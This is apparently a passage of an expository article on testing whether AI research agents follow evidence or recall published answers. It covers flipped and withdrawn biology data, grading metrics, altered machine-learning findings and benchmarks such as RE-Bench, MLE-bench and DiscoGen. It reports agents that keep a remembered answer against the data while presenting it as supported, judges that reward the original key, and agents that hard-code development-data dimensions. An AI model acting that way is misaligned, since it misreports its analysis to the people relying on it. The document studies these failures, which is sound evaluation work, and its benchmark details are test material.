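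The agents rank very differently by EGA than by accuracy. Sonnet 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6-Sol answered every question correctly on the original data but had the two lowest EGA scores, while Haiku 4.5, the least accurate, had the highest. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.54, which is not statistically significant with only six agents. Haiku's lead is partly due to the generous rule for withdrawals, which gave it credit when it changed its answer without saying that evidence was missing. Under the strict variant, all six agents fall to between 17% and 28%, though the order stays inverted.

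Haiku, the weaker model, followed the data more. It also knew the fewest answers without data, so it had less prior knowledge to rely on. Zhang and Li see this as a sign that prior knowledge competes with the evidence, but a comparison within the Claude results does not support that idea. Flips succeeded in 62% of runs where the model's answer without data had been correct and in 57% where it had been wrong. If knowing the answer made agents ignore the data, the first figure should be lower.

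### Hiding the names of the genes

Zhang and Li tested the idea more directly with anonymisation. In ten questions that name genes, they replaced each name with an opaque code such as G21386, using the same code in the data, the question, the options and the background text. They also removed other labels that would identify the gene. The reference statistic still supported the same option on every version of all ten questions. An agent could do the same analysis, but it could no longer use what it knew about genes such as PECAM1.

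| Claude agents on ten gene questions (%) | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with data | 94 | 91 |
| Accuracy without data | 87 | 27 |
| Follows the flip | 58 | 93 |
| Score after withdrawal | 79 | 52 |
| EGA | 39 | 69 |

When the names were hidden, accuracy without data dropped almost to the level of guessing among four options, while accuracy with data barely changed, so the agents could evidently do the analysis. They also followed the reversed evidence nearly every time, and the two GPT models changed in the same way. One question remained easy without data because the models recognised the study from its description and remembered its finding about an eye disease. Excluding that question changes the results little, and hiding the names still raises the rate at which agents follow the reversed evidence from 54% to 93%.

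The score fell by less after withdrawal, because agents could still work by elimination. They looked up the three remaining genes, found that none fitted, and picked the code that was missing from the file. Some explicitly said they had done this.

LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, the company's account of a separate test, reports a similar observation. In questions about immune cells in melanoma, agents often relied on well-known marker genes when the data called for combining evidence of which cells had multiplied with evidence of which were physically engaged with the tumour or with cells presenting its proteins.

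Other researchers have kept the data fixed and changed what the agent believes. In finance, *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave agents identical samples and varied one sentence of the instructions. When told that market timing was very unlikely to work, Claude Opus concluded in 32% of cases that a timing signal was real. This rose to 46% with neutral instructions and 61% when it was told that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal. Some of this change is reasonable, because the signals were faint or absent and earlier findings should carry some weight when the data are weak. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned agents opposing beliefs in political science, public health, psychology and biology, and they often reported opposing conclusions from the same data and question. Both results fit the view that an agent's expectations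 can affect what it reports, even when it is able to analyse the evidence.

### When agents have little to remember

The simulated genetics problems remove most of the advantage of memory, but the agents often failed them even on the original data. Opus 5.5 passed 42% of runs, Sonnet 5 passed 17% and Haiku 4.5 passed none. Li and Ho also report low pass rates on the full set of 129 problems, with 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. They found that models often spotted a warning sign in the data but didn't change their analysis, much as the single-cell agents noticed a missing gene and answered anyway.

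With so few correct answers, EGA would not be very informative, so Zhang and Li used another measure, transform consistency. They take the agent's answer on the original data, change it by the same rule that the flip applies to the correct answer, and check whether the result matches the agent's answer on the flipped data. One problem concerns how strongly two stretches of DNA touch in patients compared with controls. The correct difference is 2.40, which becomes −2.40 when the groups are swapped. Opus 5.5 answered 1.87 and then −1.87. Both answers were the wrong size, but the second was the negative of the first, as the rule requires.

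The Claude agents' answers were consistent in this sense 53% of the time across the four problems. Two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time, so the inconsistency probably comes from unreliable analysis more than from ignoring the edit. The agents were worse at reporting that evidence had been withdrawn. In two problems, Zhang and Li shuffled the genetic data or the measured traits among individuals, which destroys any link between them, and no agent noted that the signal was gone. But the agents did report effects near zero, which fairly describes a shuffled dataset, and a shuffled column, unlike a deleted gene, leaves nothing visibly missing.

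### Graders that reward the original answer

Even if an agent follows the new evidence, the grader may mark it down. Zhang and Li measure this with the flip AUC, which compares a run that followed the flip, $r^+$, with one that did not, $r^-$. If $M$ is the grader's score,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{flip}} = \Pr[M(r^+) > M(r^-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[M(r^+) = M(r^-)].$$

A grader that always ranks the run that followed the evidence higher gets 1, and one that ranks them no better than chance gets 0.5. The benchmark's own scoring gets 0.11. On the PECAM1 question it gets zero, because all 11 runs that ignored the flip received full credit and all five that followed it received none. The overall figure is above zero because some runs that ignored the flip chose a third option and also received no credit, and ties count as half.

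This result is almost guaranteed for a grader that only compares letters. The answer key still holds the original answer, so the grader marks any other answer wrong, and a designer who flips the data can simply update the key. The result is less obvious for language models acting as judges. They received the question, the original answer, a condensed log of the analysis and the agent's conclusion. They could in principle have detected that the analysis contradicted the key, but they still sided with the key. The flip AUC was 0.12 with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge and 0.10 with GPT-5.6-Sol, so the fault isn't limited to one company's models.

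In one withdrawal, for example, Zhang and Li removed all the samples with deep tooth decay from a study of which genes respond to it. Agents on all three scaffolds reported that there were no such samples, but still named the original answer, VCAM1. Opus explicitly based its answer on the gene's known function. The benchmark gave all three answers full credit, and the Opus judge gave each 7 out of 10. The agents' own reports were a better guide than these scores. After a flip, agents claimed that the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer, compared with 84% of the runs that switched.

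This matters even when the tester never edits any data, because published answers and supplied data can disagree by accident, as the four discarded questions show. A judge that grades by the answer key will then penalise the more careful agent.

### What the repairs fix

Zhang and Li added a fifth option to the multiple-choice questions, stating that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents never chose it when the evidence was intact but chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs. With the option available, their score against the original answer in withdrawal runs fell from 77% to 31%. For example, with one gene deleted, Sonnet 5 had answered from what it called "a low-confidence extrapolation", but it abstained when given the extra option on the same file. The option helps less with marker genes, where agents still work by elimination. It also does little for flips, since flipped data do support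 an answer, and 21% of those runs still kept the original answer.

Zhang and Li changed the judge's instructions to specify that matching the original answer was not enough and that answers unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low. The flip AUC rose sharply, to 0.83 for the Opus judge and 0.73 for the GPT judge, and both judges were about as stable under null edits as before. With the new instructions, the Opus judge gave the three tooth-decay answers 3 out of 10. It still gave too much credit to some answers after a withdrawal, and no human experts have checked its grades.

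Transform consistency gives credit to agents like the one that answered 1.87 and −1.87, which the ordinary grader had scored zero on both versions. It requires a problem whose correct answer changes by an exact rule, which is easy to arrange in a simulation but rare in published studies. It also gives credit to answers that are consistently wrong, so it can't replace the accuracy score.

### When keeping the original answer is reasonable

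Zhang and Li used only 18 questions, which they chose because a single statistic could settle each one. The agents usually needed only five or six turns. Memory might matter more or less on questions that require several linked analyses. Even for these 18, the estimates are imprecise. Opus 5.5 followed 59% of flips, with a 95% interval from 39% to 80%. Zhang and Li built and checked every edit by hand, which is the main obstacle to doing this at scale.

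The multiple-choice format also pushes agents towards the original answer. An agent that must choose a letter loses nothing by guessing, and its best guess after a deletion is the textbook gene. The wording can also make that guess correct. In the PECAM1 question, agents must say which gene "was used", which reads as a question about what the researchers did, and editing the data file doesn't change that. An agent could therefore answer PECAM1 after the flip without having misjudged the data.

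A scientist might also distrust data that contradict well-established biology. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, a study of altered physical laws, states the condition for changing one's mind. In the notation used here,

$$\log\frac{P(c' \mid E)}{P(c^* \mid E)} = \log\frac{P(E \mid c')}{P(E \mid c^*)} + \log\frac{P(c')}{P(c^*)}.$$

A model should accept the new answer only when the data favour it by more than earlier knowledge favoured the old one. In one flip, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, the gene for a light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Sonnet 5 measured the activity correctly, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods from general knowledge. Suppose one file in a thousand contains this sort of labelling error. The measurement can then favour cones by at most about a thousand to one, because a labelling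 error would produce it even if the textbooks were right. Anyone whose earlier knowledge favoured rods by more than that should still answer rods. Sonnet was also right that the column was mislabelled, because Zhang and Li had tampered with it.

Zhang and Li reply that a scientist who doubted the data would mention the conflict, but most runs that kept the original answer never did. They add that agents followed only 67% of the flips that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, so distrust cannot be the whole explanation.

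Zhang and Li's results for individual questions weaken the second point. Of the seven questions about cell proportions, the Claude agents followed the flip in every run on four, in two-thirds of runs on a fifth, and never on the other two. Zhang and Li say that one of those last two allows a second valid analysis. Without that question, agents followed 78% of these ordinary-looking flips, compared with 58% of those that changed a gene's values. So agents do seem more willing to accept a reversal that could have happened in nature.

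Anonymisation can't separate the two explanations either. Hiding the gene names stops an agent from recalling the textbook answer and from noticing that the data contradict it, so agents should follow the flipped data more often under either explanation. A better test might ask two questions about each file, one about what the data show and one about what is probably true. Sonnet could then have answered "cones" to the first and "rods" to the second, and a grader could have marked both correct.

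## Changing the architecture or the allowed operations

Zhang and Li could change the right answer by editing a file, because their agents analysed data that other people had collected. An agent doing machine learning research usually makes its own data by training or testing a model. A designer can change what it finds by altering that model or banning some of the operations the agent would normally use. Finding the new answer can take dozens of training runs, even though the edit itself may be one line of code.

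### Altering a finding step by step

The following example is an illustration, not an existing test. It concerns Transformers, the networks behind current language models. Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Many training recipes begin with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs in a straight line from almost zero to its maximum, $\eta_{\max}$, over the first $T$ steps:

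$$\eta(t) = \frac{t}{T}\,\eta_{\max}, \qquad t \le T.$$

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, measured how much learning-rate warm-up matters for the original Transformer design. They trained a German-to-English translation model on about 153,000 sentence pairs and scored it by BLEU, which rates translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human ones. The model scored around 34 with a 4,000-step warm-up and 8.45 without one.

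A designer starts by stating the finding with its conditions, because "warm-up matters for Transformers" is too vague to test. The score of 8.45 comes from a network that applies layer normalisation after each block, trained with the Adam optimiser at a fairly high maximum learning rate. Layer normalisation rescales a vector of numbers to a standard mean and spread. When Xiong and colleagues held the learning rate at a very low constant value, the same network trained passably without warm-up, though much more slowly. A 500-step warm-up gave 31.16 BLEU at a maximum rate of 0.0005 but only 2.77 at 0.001. A task that lets the agent pick any learning rate therefore has no single correct answer.

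Next, the designer looks for the condition that the result depends on. Here Xiong and colleagues supply a theory. If $x$ is the vector that runs through the network and $F$ is one block, the normalisation can come last or first:

$$x \leftarrow \text{LN}\big(x + F(x)\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad x \leftarrow x + F\big(\text{LN}(x)\big).$$

The second layout also has one extra normalisation at the very end. The theory concerns the gradient, the signal that determines how each weight should change. For a network with $L$ layers and vectors of length $d$, the gradient in the last layer at the start of training is at most of order

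$$d\sqrt{\ln d} \quad \text{(normalisation last)}, \qquad d\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{L}} \quad \text{(normalisation first)}.$$

With normalisation first, every block adds to $x$, so $x$ grows with depth and the final normalisation scales the gradients down accordingly. With normalisation last, each block resets the size of $x$, and the gradients near the output stay large at any depth. Full-sized steps at the start can then destabilise training, which a warm-up prevents. The measured gradients fitted this explanation: as the encoder and decoder of Xiong's translation model each grew from 6 layers to 14, the gradient stayed near 1.6 with normalisation last and shrank with normalisation first.

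The designer now changes only the position of the normalisation, moving it to the front of each block. The sentences, the optimiser, the learning rates and the question stay the same. The question might be how much warm-up affects the quality of this network's translations. The agent gets the code but isn't told that anything has changed.

Then comes the expensive part, which is finding the new answer by experiment. Two layouts, with and without warm-up, at three learning rates and with five random seeds each, make 60 training runs. The original layout needs its share of them, because a published result can fail to appear in the materials the agent will use, as Zhang and Li found with some of their biology questions. For each layout and learning rate, the designer computes

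$$\Delta = \overline{B}_{\text{with warm-up}} - \overline{B}_{\text{without}},$$

where $\overline{B}$ is the average BLEU over the seeds. The variant is usable if $\Delta$ is large in the original layout and close to zero in the altered one, judged against the spread between seeds. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest about 26 points for the first, and roughly nothing for the second, since their normalisation-first network also reached around 34 without any warm-up.

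The last step is to check whether anyone has already published the new answer, and on this step the example fails.

### When the exception is famous too

Xiong and colleagues (2020) state both halves of their result in the abstract: training without warm-up is unstable when normalisation comes last, and warm-up can safely be dropped when normalisation comes first. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021), which any large training collection probably contains, repeats both. An agent that reads the code, notices where the normalisation is and answers that dropping warm-up has "no effect" may have remembered the second half instead of running a useful experiment. This correct answer is therefore ambiguous, and the wrong answer, that warm-up is essential, is more informative because the agent's own runs should have shown otherwise.

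Picking a more obscure exception doesn't necessarily help, because it may also have been published. *GradInit* (2021) trains the normalisation-last network without warm-up by choosing its initial weights more carefully. In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), Kalra and Barkeshli analyse a Transformer with its final normalisation removed. They place it among the networks that begin training in a sharply curved region of the loss, where they expect warm-up to help considerably. That would reverse the answer a second time.

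The remembered exception can also be wrong for a given task. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a model that normalises first, with a common variant of Adam. Even a short warm-up clearly improved the final result. Runs without warm-up progressed faster at first, but then fell behind and never caught up. *Peri-LN* (2025) also used a warm-up lasting 10% of training for its normalisation-first networks, and tried 30% in case the shorter one had put them at a disadvantage. Kalra and Barkeshli propose that warm-up mainly lets a network tolerate a higher learning rate, which fits all of these results. If so, the need for warm-up depends on how high a learning rate someone wants to use and how small a loss of quality matters to them.

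This is awkward for a designer who hoped to copy the new answer from a paper. A better task could ask for the shortest warm-up that comes within one BLEU point of the 4,000-step result at a stated learning rate. A 500-step warm-up scored 31.16 at one learning rate and 2.77 at another, so the answer depends strongly on the rate and neither remembered rule would supply it. The designer would have to accept a range of answers, since the shortest warm-up will vary slightly between seeds. A no-experiment baseline would then show how often models can give an answer in that range from what they already know.

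### Reversing the claim but not the result

The closest thing to a benchmark of altered machine learning findings seems to be a set of 20 tasks in a larger project on replication. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes 310 tasks built from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has to reproduce the figure by running experiments, scaled down where necessary. It has an hour, internet access and a seventh of a graphics processor. The agent can learn the expected result from the rest of the paper.

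For the altered tasks, Falck and colleagues drew ten figures at random, five from machine learning papers and five from areas such as weather forecasting and chemistry, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write two variants of each. The first keeps the claim and swaps the dataset. Like rewording a task, this leaves the remembered answer correct, so it can't expose recall. The second keeps the setting and changes the claim, usually to its opposite. For example, a figure in the paper that introduced Adam shows that training becomes unstable at some settings without a step called bias correction. In the variant, training goes just as well without that step. In another variant, a neural network that reduces each image of a digit to two numbers separates the digits no better than the standard linear method.

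As Falck and colleagues describe the procedure, Claude rewrites the missing figure, its caption and the paper's text together, without an experiment to check that the new claim is true. The experiment the agent has to run hasn't changed, so if the original finding was sound, an agent that runs it properly will reproduce the original result and contradict the altered paper. The judge scores five things, including how closely the agent's figure matches the paper's and how well it supports the paper's claim, so an honest agent would lose marks on both. These tasks may be a reasonable test of whether an agent can work on an unfamiliar brief, which was their purpose, but they can't test recall until somebody establishes the right answers.

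For the Adam figure there may be a way to do that. Part of the bias correction adjusts the optimiser's running average of past gradients, and Kosson and colleagues find that it makes the first updates too large. If successive gradients are independent and random, it inflates the update at step $t$ by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\beta^{t}}{1-\beta^{t}}},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the past. At the usual value of 0.9, the first update is 4.4 times larger than it would otherwise be. Removing this part was one of the changes they combined to reduce the need for warm-up. So there could well be a real setting in which leaving out that half of the correction does no harm, and a designer could find it by training with and without the correction. A variant built on it would have a true answer that contradicts the original figure. (It would also need the literature check, now that Kosson and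 colleagues have published the reason.)

Falck and colleagues compared their own agent, Faraday, with OpenAI's Codex, which Faraday also uses as a tool, on the 20 tasks. Faraday scored higher on 19. They caution that nobody has validated their automatic judge on altered tasks, and Faraday had already trained on the original versions of the five machine learning figures, so the score is weak evidence about where either agent's answers came from. On the unaltered tasks, every agent did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suggest that models' training data contains less about newer work, but also that newer experiments need more computing power and are harder to scale down to an hour. Both explanations seem plausible, and the trend is consistent with either.

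### Taking away the standard parts

A designer can also leave the question open and forbid the usual solution, as the AI evaluation organisation METR does in one task of its RE-Bench benchmark. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), RE-Bench compares agents with human experts in seven open-ended machine learning environments and takes the best of several attempts within a time budget. In the restricted-architecture task, the agent must build a masked language model, which fills in hidden words in a text, without division or exponentiation.

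The ban removes most of what makes a Transformer a Transformer.

| Standard part | What it needs | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights (softmax), $e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$ | Exponentials and division | Combining neighbouring words with fixed learned weights |
| Layer normalisation, $(v-\mu)/\sigma$ | Division | Careful choice of initial weights |
| Smooth activation functions | Usually exponentials | ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero |
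| Ready-made convolution layer | Only sums and products, but off limits | Rebuilding it from permitted operations |

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which tests new ways of passing research on to agents, gives the score as

$$S = \log(\ell - 1.5),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on held-out text, so lower is better. An untrained starting network scores 1.84 and the official solution 1.13. With natural logarithms, those are losses of about 7.8 and 4.6. The official solution uses statistics on which words tend to appear side by side, plus a convolution assembled by hand from permitted operations, and learns how to weight the two.

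Amazon ran the same task on one of its own models and describes the rules differently. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) lists "basic arithmetic" among the permitted operations and has the agent adapt a pretrained network instead of an untrained one. Whether basic arithmetic includes division matters a great deal. The absolute value of $x$ is $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, so an agent that may divide can normalise a vector adequately by dividing it by its average absolute value. It can rebuild something close to ordinary attention in the same way. The designer therefore has to define the banned operations exactly and try to get round the ban before giving the task to an agent.

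The best score in *The Last Human-Written Paper* is 0.73, a loss of about 3.6, by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is much better than the official solution, but the agent started from a structured package of earlier findings, which identified one main architecture and noted that no run in MALT, a collection of agent transcripts, had beaten 1.13. The agent then spent around seven hours refining a single model. With the newer Sonnet 4.6, the package no longer gave an advantage over a conventional paper. The agent with the paper improved by about a third on its predecessor, while the agent with the package did about 40% worse. Four agents are too few to explain this reversal. The ban left few good options, and all four agents settled on the same kind of convolutional network.

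None of this shows whether they derived it. The task has no original answer for the agent to repeat by mistake, so it can't detect recall the way an altered variant can. It is closer to the base-9 addition problems that Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, where the model has to adapt a familiar procedure that no longer works. Memory still helps with that. Convolutions and word-pair statistics are old tools for modelling text, and *GradInit* reports that a published method for training a translation Transformer without layer normalisation scores 34.5 BLEU, against 35.6 for a standard one. The official solution is now published too, in *The Last Human-Written Paper*.

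*ResearchGym* (2026) also scores agents on measured performance, with the original researchers' result as a rough upper limit, but it doesn't restrict their methods. It limits recall by drawing its tasks from award-winning papers published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Newer models will need tasks from newer papers, whereas a ban on division still excludes the standard Transformer regardless of what a model has read, though the model may recall a substitute that someone has already described.

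### How much of an agent's strategy is familiar

Banning a standard part changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent would otherwise have relied on it. There is good evidence that agents do rely on such parts. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude Opus agents improve models on eight datasets of tables, images and text. Whenever an agent reached a new best score, a second agent condensed its strategy into a message of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent then tried to match the result using only that message and the training data.

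With 32 tokens, the third agent came within 5% of the first, or beat it, at 38 of 41 such points. In one language-modelling run, the first agent had made about 30 non-default choices, yet 16 tokens were enough to reproduce its performance. Those tokens were shorthand for familiar settings, such as 12 layers, a width of 768, the Muon optimiser, a certain activation function and a batch size. Performance dropped sharply at eight tokens.

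A message this short works only because the receiving agent already has the knowledge to use Muon and set up a network of that size. In that sense the strategies consist of remembered parts, but this doesn't show that the agents remembered which parts would win. When Bertran and colleagues sent an empty message, the third agent did no better than the first agent's opening attempt, so the message must have added something to general knowledge, which the first agent had apparently learned by experiment. Bertran and colleagues also cite the first agent's gradual improvement as evidence that it had not memorised the test data, though they accept that only newly collected datasets would settle the question.

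The length of a message is a poor guide to whether the agent recalled the finding. "Warm-up makes no difference" is very short, and an agent might arrive at it through 60 training runs or by remembering a survey. The study does suggest that a small architectural change will often leave all the familiar techniques available, so the agent can succeed with a routine search. Repeating the experiment under a ban like the one in RE-Bench would be informative. If the messages then had to be much longer, the first agent would probably have found something that the others couldn't reconstruct from a few familiar names.

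### Networks with a mechanism put in on purpose

In interpretability, a designer can avoid the effort of finding the new answer by building it into the network. One approach is to write a short program and use a compiler called Tracr to translate it directly into a Transformer's weights. Another is to train a small network while forcing chosen components to perform chosen functions, as researchers did for a collection of networks called InterpBench. Both approaches were developed to check interpretability methods against a known mechanism, but the networks could also serve as altered versions of published findings.

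Claude could recite the published indirect-object circuit, whose example sentence has the names Mary, John, John in that order. A designer could build a network that also completes the sentence with "Mary" but uses a cruder rule: if the third name matches the first, output the second name; otherwise, output the first. The two networks would behave alike on ordinary sentences of this kind. But if Anna gives the drink instead of John, the crude network will always answer "Mary", the first name, so an agent that experiments with a third person could discover the rule. An agent that reports the published circuit would be describing a different network from the one it was given.

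The altered model has to use a different mechanism from the published one. Moving the published heads to new positions would be a much weaker change, because the agent's account of what each head does would still be correct, and it would pass by reciting those functions and looking up the locations.

Such a network also gives the tester a more reliable answer key than a published circuit, whose human descriptions can be wrong about individual heads. The designer should still verify the key by disabling components one at a time and checking that the output changes as the program implies, particularly in a trained network, which can develop a second route to the answer alongside the intended one. A compiled network's weights, however, can look nothing like those of an ordinary trained model. An agent may notice this, set aside what it remembers about GPT-2 and investigate carefully, and the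 tester would still not know how it handles a network that looks familiar.

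## Changing the dataset or the hidden facts

A designer can also keep the network the same and change what the agent learns from, such as a dataset or a simulated laboratory that returns results when the agent requests them. Benchmark papers present several different changes of this kind as ways to stop agents from relying on memory, but only some make the original answer wrong.

### Four changes to the data

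Suppose a study found that a classifier of animal photographs becomes more accurate when mirrored copies of every picture are added to its training set, which is a standard technique. To test whether an agent is just repeating that finding, a designer could change the data in four ways.

| Change | In the example | Does the original answer survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Remove the dataset's name and call the animals A, B and C | Yes |
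| Replacement | Use another real dataset, such as photographs of cars or images of letters | Unknown until somebody runs the experiment |
| Editing | Give left-facing and right-facing animals different labels | No, because mirrored copies now have the wrong labels |
| Changing the hidden state | Let the agent order training runs from a simulator, and change the rule that produces the results | No, if the designer picks a suitable rule |

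Renaming the dataset, as Zhang and Li did with genes when they anonymised them, leaves a recalled answer correct, just as rewording does. The effect of replacing the dataset is harder to predict. A finding about mirrored images should hold for cars, because a mirrored car is still a car, but mirroring may well harm a classifier of letters, because a mirrored "b" looks like a "d".

One way to create a flip is to edit the data until they support a different conclusion. Another is to change a simulator's hidden state, which leaves no altered file for the agent to open. The instructions and background material stay word for word the same, and the agent encounters the change only in the results of experiments it requests.

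### Renaming old competitions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) includes an early test of renaming that is now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark gave agents 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. An agent had 24 hours per contest and earned a medal if its model would have ranked high enough among the human entries. Winners often publish their methods, so a language model's training data could have included them.

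Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing the contest's name, every reference to Kaggle and any text not needed for the task. They then ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in AIDE, an agent program built for such contests. It won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. Given the standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points, the true fall could be about two points, or a quarter of the score.

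They also estimated how familiar each contest was to the base model behind GPT-4o. For a text of $n$ tokens, familiarity was the average probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

They averaged this over the contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, and found no correlation with the agent's performance.

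The unchanged medal rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a remembered method still works when the contest's name is removed. In Zhang and Li's test, hiding gene names also barely changed accuracy, and only the flips showed how much the names had mattered. Models may also have recognized the contests from their data. Chan and colleagues report rewriting only the contest descriptions, and they mention that GPT-4's base model could continue several rows of a well-known dataset of Titanic passengers. They also warn that their results may not hold for later models.

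The closest successor to this test seems to be *ML2B* (2025), which compared short, structured task descriptions with obscured ones on ten contests also in MLE-bench. The structured versions did better on five, and the obscured format produced failed runs on five. *ML2B* takes this to mean that clear writing helps agents understand a task without helping them remember a solution. But the descriptions differ in both how clear they are and how easy they are to recognise, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

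*MLE-STAR* (2025) instead had a language model compare an agent's finished solutions with 25 popular discussion posts from seven contests, and reports that the solutions were sufficiently new. This check should catch copied code but could easily miss a borrowed strategy. *CoMind* (2025) tested its agent on replacement contests, entering it in eight that were still running. *AgentGA* (2026) did not try to remove contaminated contests, and states that its scores reflect whatever the models already knew.

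### Recombining datasets with a generator

Replacement takes much less work if a program assembles the tasks. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, which assembles them from a short configuration file. The agent has to write part of a learning algorithm, and DiscoGen tests the algorithm on datasets the agent hasn't seen.

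The file sets seven things: the area of machine learning, the parts of the algorithm the agent may rewrite, the datasets it may experiment on, the datasets it is scored on, the software variant, the goal (performance, speed or energy use), and whether the editable parts start empty or with working code.

One example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent must write two files, one for the network and one for the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce). Both start as templates that specify only the inputs and outputs. The other parts, including the optimiser and the training loop, are fixed, and DiscoGen overwrites any changes to them before the final test. While developing its algorithm, the agent can train on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and Freeway, a road-crossing game. DiscoGen then uses the finished algorithm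 to train new models on Pusher, in which a robot arm moves an object, and Craftax, a survival game. It creates the code for this test only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't look up which datasets will be used.

For an area with $m$ editable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ software variants, the number of possible tasks is usually

$$N = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot b \cdot (2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1).$$

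The 2 is the number of starting points and the 3 is the number of goals. Each part is either editable or fixed, and at least one must be editable. Each dataset can be used for development, for the final test or not at all, and the last bracket counts only arrangements with at least one development dataset and one test dataset. The reinforcement learning area in the example has 6 parts, 13 datasets and 3 variants, which gives about 1.8 billion tasks.

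The 14 areas together give about 99 billion tasks. This total overstates the variety, because 98% of the tasks belong to a single area, in which several programs learn together, and many tasks differ by only one dataset. The median area has about 60,000 tasks.

Goldie and colleagues tested three open models on a fixed selection of tasks with empty templates. The best overall, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced a valid solution in 71% of attempts when it had to write one part and in 41% when it had to write them all. On the hidden datasets, its Elo rating (a scale borrowed from chess) was 998, compared with 1144 for the standard algorithms. A gap of that size usually means the standard algorithm would win about 70% of comparisons. DeepSeek could have matched the standard algorithms by writing out their code. The gap was smaller on the development datasets, at 1031 against 1129, so some of DeepSeek's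 algorithms were probably fitted too closely to the data it had worked with. In the most extreme cases, agents had written the dimensions of the development data into the code. All three models date from 2025, and stronger agents may do considerably better.

### Methods that have to work in several settings

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also requires a method to work beyond the setting in which the agent developed it. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning, including language models, robotics, forecasting and causal reasoning. In each task, the agent tries to improve one component, such as an optimiser or a training objective, and the benchmark tests the result in at least three settings, which may be different datasets, environments or model sizes.

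The agent starts with the complete code of at least three strong human methods. It can edit only the component in question. Where it could make the model bigger, a parameter cap stops it from winning by size alone. In the main experiments it had 20 actions, at most three of which could be tests.

On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The scores $S_k$ for the $K$ settings are then combined by a geometric mean,

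$$S = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} S_k\Big)^{1/K}.$$

A method that scores 60 in two settings and zero in a third gets zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0 across the 12 areas, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. The best human methods averaged 42.6, which is below 50 because different methods win on different measures and settings. Opus beat the human score in robotics and optimisation, though. Newer models have since replaced all three, which dates the ranking more than the test's design.

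The evidence on whether the agents' methods carried over to other settings is mixed. Lyu and colleagues marked one setting in each task as unlike the others, and for most models the gap between that setting and the rest shrank from the first proposal to the final one. But in a separate experiment, they hid one of three settings and ran long automated searches using feedback from the other two. Scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden one fell. A few rounds of revision seem to have improved the methods generally, whereas the long searches tailored them to the two visible settings.

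To limit the benefit of memory, Lyu and colleagues turned off web search and included the strongest published method they could reproduce as one of the baselines, so an agent that recalls a known method is unlikely to beat the best baseline score. Copying is still a reasonable strategy, though. Human experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined pieces of the methods they had been shown. The weaker models' scores depended noticeably on which of those methods their code resembled. The agents did not need to remember these methods, because the prompt included them.

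### Why an unfamiliar combination is weaker evidence than a flip

In DiscoGen and MLS-Bench, the new setting doesn't make any particular remembered answer wrong. If an agent's work will be tested on Pusher and Craftax in DiscoGen, the agent can write a well-known loss function from memory, and that function will probably work, because methods become well known by working on many problems. Recall is therefore about as likely as derivation to produce a good score. Either could also produce a poor score, as could a bug.

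One way to express the difference is as a likelihood ratio,

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{derivation})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{recall})}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a finding is flipped, an agent that works from the data gives the new answer 90% of the time, and one that relies on memory gives it by accident 5% of the time. Giving the new answer then favours derivation over recall by 18 to 1. If the same two agents would do well on a new combination of datasets 60% and 50% of the time, a good score favours derivation by only 1.2 to 1. This second ratio will stay close to one whenever standard methods carry over to the new data.

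Hiding the final datasets prevents the agent from fitting its algorithm to the test, but the agent can still recall a general method without knowing what the test will be.

A designer could still use DiscoGen's datasets to make a proper altered variant. Goldie and colleagues report that the ranking of the agents' algorithms changes between datasets within a single task, and the ranking of standard methods may change too. If most researchers know that method A beats method B on a famous dataset, the designer could look for an obscure dataset on which B wins and ask which method is better there. An agent that repeated the famous result would be wrong, and the designer wouldn't have to alter the data. The designer would need to check the reversal in the same way as the new answer in the warm-up example.

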